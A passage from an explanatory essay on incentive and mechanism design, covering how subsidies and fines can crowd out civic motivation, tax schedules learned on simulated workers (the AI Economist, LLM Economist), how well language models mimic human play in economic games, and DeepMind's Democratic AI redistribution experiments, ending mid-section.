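Suppose a government wants people to take ten hours of first-aid training. The tenth hour costs a typical citizen $20 in time and effort, and brings $4 of personal benefit and $12 of moral satisfaction, which leaves a gap of $4. A planner who ignores crowding out offers $4 an hour. If λ is −0.5, this offer also removes $2 of moral satisfaction, so the citizen stops short of ten hours. The subsidy needed is the gap divided by 1 + λ, which is $8. If the subsidy instead increases moral satisfaction and λ is 0.25, $3.20 is enough.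 The government therefore needs a larger subsidy to reach a fixed target when there is crowding out, but no subsidy can reach it if λ is −1 or lower.

If the objective is the citizens' total welfare, the planner should raise the subsidy until

(benefit to others of one more unit − *s*) × (extra units per dollar of subsidy) + λ × (units contributed) = extra administrative cost per dollar of subsidy,

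where the units are those of one citizen. The planner subtracts *s* from the benefit to others because the last unit costs the citizen *s* more than the benefit and satisfaction it brings, and the subsidy only makes up the difference. The term with λ is the satisfaction that citizens gain or lose on what they contribute already.

Crowding out is a reason to lower the subsidy, because the subsidy brings in fewer extra units and takes away some satisfaction. But people also contribute less, and if the project has strongly diminishing returns, an extra unit is then worth more, which is a reason to raise the subsidy. In Bowles and Hwang's simulation of such a project with 10,000 citizens, the best subsidy is 0.671 when λ is 0 and 0.769 when λ is −0.9. Even with the larger subsidy, contributions per person fall from 0.215 to 0.024. As λ gets closer to −1, the best subsidy drops to zero. If every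 unit is equally valuable regardless of how many there are, stronger crowding out always reduces the best subsidy.

The planner has to know λ, much as a city setting a road toll has to know how much drivers care about one another. People may also differ in their λ. A planner who knew everyone's λ could offer each citizen a different subsidy, but Bowles and Hwang point out that planners rarely have this information and that treating people differently because of their values might be illegal or unacceptable.

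A subsidy might also affect the values that parents teach their children. *Incentives, Socialization, and Civic Preferences* (Hwang and Bowles, 2017) models a society in which some people always contribute, others do so only when it pays, and people admire anyone they believe to be civic-minded. Suppose 20% of people are civic-minded and a quarter of the rest also contribute. Then 40% contribute, and an observer will think that a contributor has a 50% chance of being civic-minded. If a subsidy raises the share of the others who contribute from a quarter to a half, this chance falls to a third. Contributing then earns less admiration, so parents have less reason to raise civic-minded children. But the subsidy also makes civic-mindedness less expensive, and Hwang and Bowles prove that in their model this effect is always stronger, so the loss of admiration weakens the subsidy's effect but never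 reverses it.

### Evidence that incentives work

Fines for late parents have succeeded elsewhere. In January 2013 the French town of Asnières-sur-Seine introduced them at its 32 after-school centres. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, estimate that late pick-ups fell by about 40%, from 159 a month to 96. They had no centres without fines for comparison, and extrapolated the figure of 159 from the 11 centres that had kept proper records. At those 11 centres, late pick-ups between January and May fell from 271 to 157. Some centres may have recorded lateness less carefully before the fines, in which case the real fall was larger.

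The town's fines were harsher than Haifa's. Families paid €1 to €10 per quarter of an hour, depending on their income, and the town could exclude children whose parents were repeatedly late. The town had also spent a year working out the scheme with staff and parents, and justified it by pointing out that the staff had families to go home to. Deschamps and Pénin think this explanation protected the parents' sense of duty. But the threat of exclusion would also have worked on selfish parents, who could no longer assume that a fine was the worst that could happen. Because the town combined these measures, its success doesn't show which of them mattered.

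Blood donation was the first case in which researchers suspected that payment might reduce giving. Richard Titmuss argued around 1970 that paying donors makes people less willing to give. Deschamps and Pénin cite early studies in which moderate payments reduced the amount of blood that students offered, while larger payments raised it again. Bowles and Hwang cite a later experiment by Mellström and Johannesson that suggests Titmuss may have been right about women but not about men. Even if he was right about some donors, a blood service that pays enough may collect more blood, though it will also pay people who would have given for free.

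*Economic Incentives and Social Preferences* (Bowles and Polania-Reyes, 2012) surveyed fifty experiments and found that incentives often affected people's social preferences, crowding them out more often than crowding them in. This is good evidence against separability, but it doesn't show that most incentives backfire. Experimenters interested in crowding out naturally choose tasks that people already feel some duty to do, and an incentive can lose some of its effect and still be worth using. Bowles and Hwang write that "incentives work", especially rewards for things that people had little reason to do before.

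Public-spirited people may also need protection from knaves before they will cooperate. Students at Hokkaido University in Japan contributed more to a common fund when they knew that others would be punished for failing to cooperate, even though their own material incentives had not changed. They seem to have been willing to cooperate as long as nobody could take advantage of them. A penalty aimed at selfish people can therefore encourage everyone else to cooperate, which is a better argument for Hume's maxim than the claim that the maxim does no harm.

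Designers can also try to strengthen public spirit directly. The economist Albert Hirschman thought that a prohibition could work better than a charge of the same size because it marks the behaviour as wrong. Galbiati and Vertova tested a similar idea by telling players how much they were obliged to contribute. Players gave more when the stated obligation was higher, even though the rewards and penalties gave them no extra reason to. When Ireland introduced a modest tax on plastic shopping bags in 2002, use of the bags fell by 94%. Bowles believes that the tax helped make carrying one embarrassing.

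## Tax schedules designed for simulated citizens

A planner who uses Bowles and Hwang's formula has to know how people will respond to a subsidy before setting it. Governments can't easily find this out, because testing tax rates on a real population is slow and raises ethical problems. Some researchers therefore create simulated workers, try many tax schedules on them and keep the one that scores best. A program designs the schedule, but the workers still pursue their own reward and the researchers still choose the objective, as is standard.

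### The AI Economist

Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built an early system of this kind at the software company Salesforce. Four workers move around a small video-game world, gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. A house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and earns its builder 10 to 30 coins, depending on skill. The journal version (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) adds simulations with ten workers.

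Each game lasts ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner, another program, sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. At the end of the year, it collects the tax and divides it equally among the workers. The planner has data on what workers own and earn but not on how skilled they are. As in Mirrlees's scheme, the tax a worker owes depends only on their own income.

Each worker maximises

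utility = (*C*^(1 − *η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) − *L*,

where *C* is the worker's coins, *L* is the labour he or she has done, and *η* determines how quickly extra coins lose their value. Suppose *η* is 0.5 and Mona has 100 coins. A house that earns her 21 coins adds 2 to her utility, so she builds it if the work costs her 1.5. A 50% tax cuts the gain to about 1, and she stops building. If she already had 400 coins, the gain would be about 1 even without the tax. Nobody else's coins appear in the formula, so she feels neither envy nor sympathy.

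The planner maximises equality times productivity. Productivity is the workers' total income. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, rescaled to run from 0 when one worker has everything to 1 when all have the same amount. If three workers have 100 coins each and the fourth has 700, equality is 0.4 and the score is 400. If a tax leaves three workers with 150 each and the fourth with 450, the total falls from 1,000 to 900, but equality rises to 0.67 and the score to 600. This score does not include the workers' effort. Zheng and colleagues also tried an objective that does, an average of the workers' utilities with more weight on those who earn less.

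The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error, in two loops:

1. In the inner loop, the workers play under the current tax rates and adjust their behaviour to increase their own utility.
2. In the outer loop, the planner adjusts the tax rates to increase its score, given how the workers respond.

The loops run at the same time, which makes training unstable. Every change in the rates changes what the workers should do, and workers who haven't adapted give the planner misleading results. If they face high taxes before they have learned to earn anything, they may learn to do nothing. In the 2022 version, Zheng and colleagues introduced labour costs and then taxes gradually, and trained the workers under random rates before the planner started learning.

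In the 2020 version, the learned schedule produced 47% more equality and 11% less total income than no taxes. It scored 16% higher than the next best schedule, which came from a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. US federal rates did no better than Saez's. In the 2022 version, the learned schedule scored 12% higher than Saez's with four workers and 8.6% higher with ten. It also beat the federal rates and no taxes in all six versions of the game, although in one its lead over the federal rates could have been due to chance.

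Saez's formula for the tax rate at a given income is

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *αe*).

Here *G* is how much the designer values an extra coin for people above that income, compared with the average person, and *α* depends on how incomes are distributed. The elasticity *e* is the percentage by which people's income rises when the share they keep rises by 1%. To check their method, Zheng and colleagues simulated 100 workers who only choose how much to work and don't affect each other. The planner learned almost the same rates as the formula gives.

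In the house-building game, workers do affect each other. When the planner raised the rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins, the most skilled builder bought less wood and stone. Prices for wood and stone fell, and the poorest workers earned less even though they were far below that bracket. Saez's formula leaves out such effects. A standard estimate from the simulated data put *e* at 0.87, but the formula worked best when the researchers set *e* to about 3. With *G* at 0.5 and *α* at 1.5, raising *e* from 0.87 to 3 would cut the rate from 28% to 10%.

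### High rates and human players

Tacchetti and colleagues say the learned schedule had marginal rates above 50% at all income levels, and up to 80% for low earners. They doubt that voters would accept this. Zheng and colleagues described their schedule somewhat differently in 2022. In the four-worker game, the highest rates were on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, with lower rates on either side. The schedules varied a good deal between versions of the game.

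High marginal rates on low incomes don't necessarily make the poor worse off. If Mona earns 20 coins, pays 14 in tax at a 70% rate, and receives 40 as her equal share of the revenue, she ends up with 46. A high rate on the first few coins also collects money from everyone who earns more, without reducing how much they keep of each additional coin, which may be why the planner raised it. But Mona keeps only 30% of anything extra she earns, and real voters might object to that even if they came out ahead.

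Zheng and colleagues also tested a learned schedule on people, in an experiment they left out of the journal version. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under no tax, the federal rates, Saez's rates or a fixed schedule from the planner. Measured by equality times productivity, the planner's schedule did significantly better than no tax but only about as well as the federal and Saez rates. In a second batch of games, it did significantly better than all three on a score that gives poorer players more weight. Tacchetti and colleagues call the human results "somewhat equivocal".

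Unlike the simulated citizens, participants in the experiment also couldn't trade, because the researchers found no usable way to let them. Taxes on the rich therefore could not affect the poor through prices. The researchers dropped 14 of the 125 games because total income was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of connection problems or people not taking part properly. Since total income is part of the score, they may also have dropped some games that went badly for other reasons.

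Some participants blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners. The simulated workers hadn't learned to do this. Zheng and colleagues suggest that people thought they would benefit from keeping resources to themselves, but spite would look much the same. A spiteful player could also harm the others just by working less. At a tax rate of 60%, someone who earns 100 coins less reduces each of the other three players' share of the tax revenue by 15 coins.

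### The LLM Economist

In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used language models, programs trained on large amounts of text, to play the workers. Each of the 100 workers was a copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with an invented biography. One was a 32-year-old entrepreneur for whom higher taxes "feel like a punishment for success", and another was a 45-year-old teacher who thought the wealthy should pay more.

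A worker chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week, and earns those hours times a fixed skill. In the simpler version, the worker maximises

utility = (*z*^(1 − *η*) − 1) / (1 − *η*) − *ψl*^*δ*,

where *z* is income after tax and the worker's share of the revenue, *l* is hours worked, and *ψ* and *δ* determine how unpleasant the work is. This is nearly the same as Mona's utility. In the other version, the language model also judges whether someone with that biography would be satisfied with the taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of utility. Karten and colleagues set this penalty so that a wrong rate in one bracket would halve a worker's utility.

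The penalty can reflect something like a social preference, because the teacher may be unhappy if the rich pay too little. But a language model wrote the biographies and decided who was satisfied. The biographies may also have had little influence on how much the workers worked, because the prompts told them whether their last change in hours had raised or lowered their utility and whether to work more or less next.

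The planner is also a language model. At the start of each tax year, it receives the distribution of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedules so far. It then proposes raising or lowering the rate in each bracket by up to 20 percentage points. The model never changes, so any improvement comes from the growing record in its prompt. Its instructions tell it to try a variety of rates at first and later to settle on what has worked. With both instructions, it reached 85% of the best welfare score. That fell to 78% without the instruction to try a variety of rates, and to 63% without the instruction to settle on what had worked.

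Karten and colleagues measured welfare by dividing each worker's utility by their pre-tax income and adding up the results. The utility of someone earning $20,000 therefore counts five times as much as that of someone earning $100,000. In the version with the satisfaction penalty, the planner's schedule scored 93% higher than US federal rates. A search that tried small changes to the planner's schedule found one that scored 114% higher than those rates, which Karten and colleagues call a Saez solution. They write in their abstract that the planner improves on Saez, but Saez's method scored higher both with and without the penalty.

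Dissatisfaction can halve a worker's utility, so removing it can double that utility. Much of the 93% gain may therefore come from schedules that a language model judged its simulated citizens would like.

Karten and colleagues used human data only to set up the simulated population. They fitted the distribution of skills to incomes in the 2023 American Community Survey and drew on census statistics for the biographies. These data describe what people earn but not how they respond when taxes change. The evaluation compared tax schedules with one another and did not compare the simulated workers with real ones. *TaxAgent* (2025) reports that a language-model planner beat Saez's method, again in the researchers' own simulation.

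### Do language models play like people?

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) compared twelve language models with published results from human experiments. One test was ten rounds of the coin game under equal division, with 20 points per player in each round. The table shows the average percentage of their points that players contributed.

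| Players | Contribution in round 1 | Contribution in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50% | 15% |
| Simple rule based on others' contributions | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 15% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50% | 50% |
| Mistral 7B | 54% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 97% |

Eleven models completed enough games to compare. Eight of them came within 10 percentage points of people's contributions in the first round, but none did in the last round, when seven were contributing more than at the start. Llama 3.1 8B, a version of which played the workers in Karten and colleagues' study, was giving almost everything by the end. A designer would have predicted people's contributions better with the simple rule in the table, under which players contribute more when others do.

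The models were also an unreliable guide to how people respond to rule changes. People contribute more when they can pay to punish one another, but in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, the option to punish significantly reduced contributions in the last round. Changes to the prompt that should make no difference sometimes had a large effect. In a two-player game, reversing the order in which the prompt listed the two possible moves cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B.

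Bin Tareaf also tested whether the models were responding to incentives or repeating results from their training data. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split 100 points, and both get nothing if the other player refuses. People often refuse offers below about a third. Bin Tareaf changed the game so that a player who refused got 40 points, which made accepting 33 or 37 a mistake. Only the one model trained to reason at length refused nearly all offers below 40 and accepted the rest. Qwen3-32B refused offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, as if it were still playing the original game.

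These models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, and more capable ones may do better. But better reasoning can make a model less like a person. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models become free riders in public-goods games, whereas people typically start by contributing half. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), the reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory recommends in most of the auctions where bidders knew their own values, so its bids could not show which of those auctions people find difficult.

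Shah and colleagues tested five models in seven kinds of auction. They measured the average error as a percentage of the average bid that theory recommends. People's errors were about 5.6% in a second-price auction and 24.8% in a comparable auction where winners pay their own bids. In auctions where bidders knew their own values, no model roughly matched the size of people's errors in more than two of the five formats. The models also often erred in the opposite direction from people. In second-price auctions, three of them mostly bid too little, while people bid too much.

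The models matched people better on the ranking of the auctions. Three large models without extended reasoning did worse when winners paid their own bid than under the second-price rule, as people do. Every model with enough data bid more accurately with a rising clock than with sealed bids. GPT-4o's rank correlation with people across five formats was 0.60, so it put roughly eight of the ten possible pairs in the same order as people did. The smallest model, Llama 3 8B, ranked the formats the wrong way round. Shah and colleagues had to reconstruct the human bids from published averages, so the comparison is approximate. They also told every bidder to maximise expected profit, which leaves little room for spite like Ben's.

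Even when a model gets the average right, it may miss how much people differ. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), 40 people and several language models acted as sellers and set minimum prices for 60 rounds. The people's prices averaged 27, with a standard deviation of 23, and went as high as 100. The models set lower prices on average and never went above 80, yet they earned at least as much. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reports that models also miss this variation in experiments on business decisions. The variation matters to a designer because a few unusual people can decide whether a mechanism works, as the minority who hid their skill did under Piketty's tax scheme.

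Language models have had more success with surveys. Bin Tareaf cites a study in which models given interviews with a thousand people reproduced those people's survey answers, but did worse at predicting their play in economic games. Bin Tareaf also cites work that found demographic biases in simulated opinion polls. A model that can predict what people say about taxes may therefore still fail to predict how they will respond to one.

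### What a designer can learn from a simulation

Simulated workers are good at finding loopholes. In the AI Economist, high earners learned to alternate between years of high and low income. Suppose the tax is 60% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above that. Someone who earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 120 in total, but someone who earns 200 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 80. The loophole exists whether or not real people would notice it, so a designer can close it before they do. But if simulated workers find no loophole, that is much weaker evidence that none exists, because they can miss strategies. The AI Economist's workers, for example, never learned to trap one another in corners.

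A simulation can also help a designer choose which mechanisms to test on people. Shah and colleagues recommend using several language models to compare auction formats, while ignoring the size and direction of the models' errors. Their experiments with GPT-4o covered more than 1,000 auctions and cost less than $400. But a designer still needs some human results to know which models to trust, because relying on the smallest model would have meant choosing the wrong formats.

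Designers most want to know how people will behave under rules that nobody has tried. The economist Robert Lucas argued that past data are a poor guide to this, because people change their behaviour when policy changes. Zheng and colleagues say that their method avoids the problem, since their simulated workers adapt to every new schedule. The workers do adapt, but in pursuit of goals that the researchers gave them. If the researchers are wrong about what people want, more training only makes the workers better at pursuing the wrong goals. Language models don't depend on a formula for what people want in the same way, but they learned from text about people living under existing rules, so Lucas's problem applies to them too.

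A simulation of the Haifa day-care centres would have had the same limitation. If it had modelled the parents as selfish, with nothing to learn about the manager, it would have predicted that the fine would reduce lateness. To get the real result, the researchers would have had to think of the parents' guilt, or their doubts about the manager, beforehand.

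## A redistribution rule trained to win players' votes

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach developed at DeepMind called Democratic AI. The researchers trained simulated players on records of what real people had done, which reduced the risk of giving them the wrong goals. They then had a program search for the redistribution rule that most players would vote for, instead of choosing an objective such as equality or total income themselves.

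### The investment game

The game is the coin game described earlier, but it lasts ten rounds and endowments can be unequal. In each round, one of the four players receives 10 coins, and the other three receive 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the group. Everyone decides privately how many to contribute, and the common fund again grows by a factor of 1.6. The player who receives 10 coins is chosen at random, so the rich players have not earned their advantage.

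Koster and colleagues started with three standard ways to divide the fund:

- The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times their own contribution.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund according to the fraction of their endowment that each player contributed. It holds people responsible for their choices but not for how much they started with.

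Suppose Nora receives 10 coins and the others receive 4 each. Nora contributes 5, and the others contribute everything. The 17 coins grow to 27.2.

| Rule | Paid to Nora | Paid to each of the others | Nora's total, with the 5 coins she kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 6.4 | 13 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, Nora contributed half of her endowment and the others contributed all of theirs. The fractions add up to 3.5, so she gets one seventh of the fund. She ends the round with 8.9 coins, although she could have kept her 10. If she contributed all 10, she would end with 8.8, and any amount in between would also leave her with less than 10. A selfish Nora therefore contributes nothing.

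The fund then shrinks to 19.2 coins, and the other three get 6.4 each. They would get the same amount under the libertarian rule, which would give Nora a reason to contribute everything and leave her with 16. If Nora is selfish, the liberal egalitarian rule makes her worse off without making anyone better off.

In practice, rich players only partly followed this calculation. In an experiment with 756 people, poor players quickly learned to contribute more under the liberal egalitarian rule, while rich players' contributions stayed flat. Rich players also contributed less under this rule when the others were poorer, which is when the rule takes the most from them.

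### Training a program on virtual players

To be popular, a rule therefore has to avoid several problems. Equal shares encourage free riding, the libertarian rule preserves the initial inequality, and too much redistribution discourages the player with the most to contribute. Koster and colleagues searched for a better rule in four steps.

1. They collected records of several thousand people playing the game under various rules and endowments.
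2. They trained virtual players, which are neural networks that imitate the recorded play. Each network received everyone's endowments, contributions and payouts, and predicted how many coins one particular player would contribute next. It had a memory, so it could take earlier rounds into account.
3. They trained another network, the designer, to divide the fund. It played simulated games with the virtual players and adjusted its rule to win more of their votes against a rival rule. This took 10,000 updates, each based on 2,048 simulated votes.
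4. They tested the resulting rule on new people. The new records could then improve the virtual players for another round of training.

Training with real people throughout would have been too slow and expensive. But the virtual players had to predict how people would behave under a rule that nobody had played yet. Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, call this a paradox because a designer needs good models of people to find a good mechanism, but needs the mechanism to gather data for those models. Repeating the four steps helps because some of the recorded games were played under earlier versions of the learned rule.

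The designer also needed a rival to beat. Koster and colleagues built a family of rules that contains all three standard ones:

payout = *v* × relative part + (1 − *v*) × absolute part,

absolute part = 1.6 × [*w* × own contribution + (1 − *w*) × average contribution of the others].

The relative part has the same form but uses the fraction of their endowment each player contributed, scaled so that the payouts add up to the whole fund. When *w* is 1, each player's payout depends only on their own contribution. This gives the libertarian rule if *v* is 0 and the liberal egalitarian rule if *v* is 1. When *w* is ¼, everyone gets the same payout.

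In a simulated tournament among rules from this family, the liberal egalitarian rule won the most votes from virtual players whatever it was up against, so it became the rival for training. (Balaguer and colleagues later removed the need for such a rival.)

### How the virtual players voted

In pilot games, the best predictor of people's votes was relative payout, meaning what a player got from the fund divided by his or her endowment. Koster and colleagues turned this into a formula for the virtual players:

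probability of voting for rule A = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4*d*)),

where *d* is the player's total relative payout over the ten rounds under rule A minus the total under rule B. Suppose rule A pays a player four coins more over the whole game. If the player receives 4 coins a round, *d* is 1 and the probability is 80%. For Nora, who receives 10 a round, *d* is 0.4 and the probability is 64%. A designer trying to win votes will therefore often do better by giving a coin to a poor player than to a rich one, and there are three poor players for every rich one.

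Oddly, the formula ignores the coins players keep. If Nora keeps her 10 coins and gets nothing from the fund, her relative payout is 0. If she contributes all 10 and gets 8.8 back, it is 0.88, although she ends up with 1.2 fewer coins. When any player adds one coin to the fund, the group gains 0.6 coins but total payouts rise by 1.6. The formula therefore gives the designer extra credit for raising contributions. If this misrepresents what people want, the learned rule should have lost votes when real people played.

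### The rule that the program found

The learned rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one in paying players mainly according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. But it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half. Since the mechanism always pays out the whole fund, whatever low contributors lose goes to the others. Players therefore gain by contributing a larger fraction than the rest of the group.

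A designer who wants poor players' votes should still pay the rich player well, because the others gain from her contribution. If Nora contributes all 10 of her coins, they grow to 16. She needs 10 back to be no worse off than if she had kept them, which leaves 6 for the others, or 2 each. Each of them then has 8.4 coins instead of the 6.4 they would have without her. If the mechanism takes more than 6 of the 16 coins from her, a selfish Nora withdraws and the others lose their extra 2 each.

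Koster and colleagues deliberately gave the designer no memory, so its rule depends only on the current round. The rule is therefore simple enough to draw as a chart of the rich player's share for each combination of contributions. The designer also can't keep a record of any player's past behaviour.

### The vote

Each group of new players first played ten practice rounds with equal shares. They then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, in varying order. They knew the two rules only as "referees" and had to work out from experience how each divided the fund. Finally, each player voted for the rule they wanted for four more paid rounds. A rule's chance of being used equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

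The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. (The separate counts for the libertarian comparison add up to 450 votes out of 716, or 62.8%, while the article's text divides the same 450 by 740.)

Koster and colleagues also published the votes of rich and poor players separately. The table combines these counts for all the unequal endowments and shows the percentage who voted for the learned rule.

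| Rival rule | Poor players | Rich players | Both | Groups with equal endowments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 72% | 44% | 65% | 71% |
| Libertarian | 77% | 22% | 63% | 62% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 50% | 56% | 52% | 65% |

Most of the learned rule's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule came from groups with equal endowments, where there was no initial inequality to correct. In those groups, contributing more coins always means contributing a larger fraction, so the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules are identical. As expected, the learned rule did about equally well against both. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest that it won there by overpaying people who contributed a lot, which helped players learn sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

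When endowments were unequal, the learned rule and the liberal egalitarian rule were almost equally popular. In the two most unequal conditions, the learned rule got slightly less than half of the votes. The learned rule was therefore a clear improvement on the other two standard rules, but hardly any improvement on the liberal egalitarian rule in the games where redistribution mattered most.

In simulations with virtual players, the learned rule won between 51% and 52% of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule at every level of inequality. Among real players, its share ranged from 46% when the poor received 2 coins to 65% when everyone received 10. The simulations were good enough to find a popular rule, but they did not predict how its popularity would vary with inequality.

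### Competition from human referees

The standard rules are simple, so a person might have found something better. Koster and colleagues recruited 61 people who had played before to act as referees, trained them for up to an hour and paid them £2 for each vote they won. Each referee divided the fund for a group with endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. The groups also played under the learned rule.

The learned rule got 138 of the 219 votes, or 63.0%. The journal article gives 62.4%, and an earlier preprint gives 63.3%. The human referees were less willing to give rich players a low payout, and they gave poor players too little for contributing most of what they had. As a result, 69% of poor players preferred the learned rule, compared with 45% of rich ones.

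Koster and colleagues consider this a strong test, because people have a lifetime's experience of sharing things fairly and the referees could remember what each player had done. But the referees had only three full practice games, while the program had millions. So the program beat people with little practice at this task, and experienced referees might do better.

Speed is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers delayed the program's decisions, which then took 40 seconds on average, compared with 33 for the human referees. Players weren't told which referee was a person, so the experiment didn't test whether they would accept one they knew was a program.

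### Were the human data necessary?

If people simply learn to maximise their own reward, a designer could train a rule on simulated players who do the same and avoid the work of collecting thousands of human games. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second rule on simulated reward-maximising players and comparing it with the first in an experiment with 736 people.

Each reward-maximising player has a number *g* that represents generosity, starts at a random value and determines the contribution:

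contribution = endowment / (1 + e^(−*g*)).

After every round, the player works out whether a slightly higher *g* would have earned them more coins, assuming the others' contributions stayed the same, and moves *g* in the profitable direction. Some players take larger steps than others. They all know exactly how the mechanism divides the fund, which real players had to discover.

These simulated players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, a formula Koster and colleagues had derived from human votes. The two rules therefore had the same objective and differed only in what the designer had assumed about contributions. Comparing them cleanly tests that assumption, but because the second rule still relied on human votes, the experiment could not show how a designer would do with no information about how people vote.

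Overall, 57.2% of people preferred the rule trained on human play. The table shows the percentage who did so in each condition.

| Endowments | Poor players | Rich players | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 2, 2 | 50% | 70% | 55% |
| 10, 4, 4, 4 | 46% | 67% | 51% |
| 10, 6, 6, 6 | 61% | 83% | 67% |
| 10, 8, 8, 8 | 65% | 63% | 64% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10 | 48% | 49% | 48% |

When players had equal endowments, the two rules were almost identical and almost equally popular. Self-interest again describes people's behaviour well enough in this case, and the human data added nothing.

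When players had unequal endowments, the second rule paid most of the fund to the poor players and very little to the one rich player. Rich players soon stopped contributing, and groups earned less in total than under the rule trained on human play. Koster and colleagues conclude that human data "may be crucial" for designing mechanisms.

Their explanation is that when the rich player withdraws, everyone suffers, including the poor. The votes only partly support this. In the two most unequal conditions, poor players split about evenly, and the rule trained on human play won slightly more votes because rich players favoured it. People mostly voted for the rule that paid them more, so the poor probably did about equally well under both, receiving a larger share of a smaller fund under the other rule.

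The lead was largest with endowments of 6 and 8, where losing the rich player should matter less. A rich player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins when the others have 2 each, but only 10 of 34 when they have 8 each. Perhaps the rule trained on human play was not very good at keeping rich players involved when inequality was extreme. That would also explain why it did no better than the liberal egalitarian rule in those conditions.

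The virtual players' training data contained no games specifically set up with endowments of 10, 6, 6, 6 or 10, 8, 8, 8, although some pilot games used random endowments. A rule based on these virtual players still did best under those two sets of endowments, so they seem to have learned something general about how people respond to inequality.

### Selfish players or slow learners

The rich players who stopped contributing under the second rule did exactly what selfish people would do, and a designer who expected them to be selfish should have predicted this. The rule's failure is therefore not explained by people being less selfish than its design assumed.

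The problem may be that the simulated players learned too slowly. In a supplement to the preprint, Koster and colleagues say they chose settings that would help these players finish adjusting near the end of the ten rounds. A simulated rich player who gets little back may therefore keep contributing for several rounds before learning to stop, and a designer can win votes by giving those coins to the poor. Real rich players quickly stopped contributing. If this explanation is right, the human data were useful because they recorded how fast people react, and selfish simulated players who learned at a more realistic speed might have produced a better rule. Koster and colleagues did try other settings for the simulated players, but they compared the resulting rules only in simulation.

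Another experiment shows that designers can sometimes do without human data. *The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule trained on simulated players who also adjusted their contributions step by step to earn more. With real players, the rule produced higher average earnings than equal, random, libertarian or liberal egalitarian division. These players had unequal endowments, in the proportions 10, 5, 4 and 3, so inequality alone doesn't make human data necessary. The evidence is somewhat messy because many people dropped out and random choices replaced theirs. The researchers excluded these choices, 39% of all responses, from the analysis, but the remaining players had still been reacting to them.

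The objective in that experiment was the players' total earnings. A designer with this objective does worse as soon as a rich player withdraws, because each coin withheld lowers the group's total by 0.6 coins. A designer who wants votes may lose few of them if the poor get a larger share of what remains. A wrong assumption about how rich players learn could therefore do more damage when the objective is votes. Nobody has tested this directly, because *The Good Shepherd* did not include a rule trained on human play, and the Democratic AI experiment did not include one trained to maximise total earnings. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) later used a game about a shared resource to combine players modelled on human data with the objective of maximising total earnings.

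### What people were voting for

The designers hoped to learn from votes what people prefer, without anyone having to decide what is fair. So it matters whether players voted for the fairer rule or the one that paid them more.

Relative payout is a player's payout divided by their endowment. A player has the same endowment under both rules, so the division cannot change which rule pays that player more. It only changes how strongly a given number of coins affects the vote. Relative payout is therefore not a measure of fairness, even though it takes into account how much each person started with. It predicted votes well, which means that people tended to choose the rule that paid them more, and that a few extra coins mattered more to those who had little.

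The evidence for relative payout over plain payout is also mixed. In the main experiments, relative payout was the only measure that significantly predicted votes in all four comparisons (with the three standard rules and with the rule trained on reward-maximising players). But the statistical evidence was stronger for plain payout in the comparisons with the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. Adding inequality or other players' payouts made the predictions worse, which suggests that people paid little attention to how others were doing.

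After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, such as which was fairer and which would leave them personally better off. The answer about personal benefit was by far the best predictor of the vote. Answers about fairness, cooperation and the good of the group also predicted it, so Koster and colleagues describe the voting as mostly but not exclusively self-interested.

Even this may overstate the role of fairness, because people who have just voted for a referee may then say good things about it. Players described the learned rule as more transparent and predictable than equal division, though it is hard to believe that any rule could be. If they judged transparency by how much they liked the referee, they may have judged fairness the same way.

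However, people chose the learned rule over the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules more often than their payouts and the group's contributions would predict. They may have liked seeing free riders lose out, or noticed something else that the researchers didn't measure.

The votes also depended on the setting. The voters were online workers in Britain and the United States who earned up to £8, and they judged each rule after ten rounds with the same three strangers. They might have voted differently if the rich players had earned their coins, or if someone had explained the principles behind the rules. Tacchetti and colleagues also warn that participants who know their choices will train a mechanism may try to influence it. The final vote was safe from strategic voting, but the process that produced the learned rule was not designed to prevent strategic behaviour.

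### Outvoting the rich player

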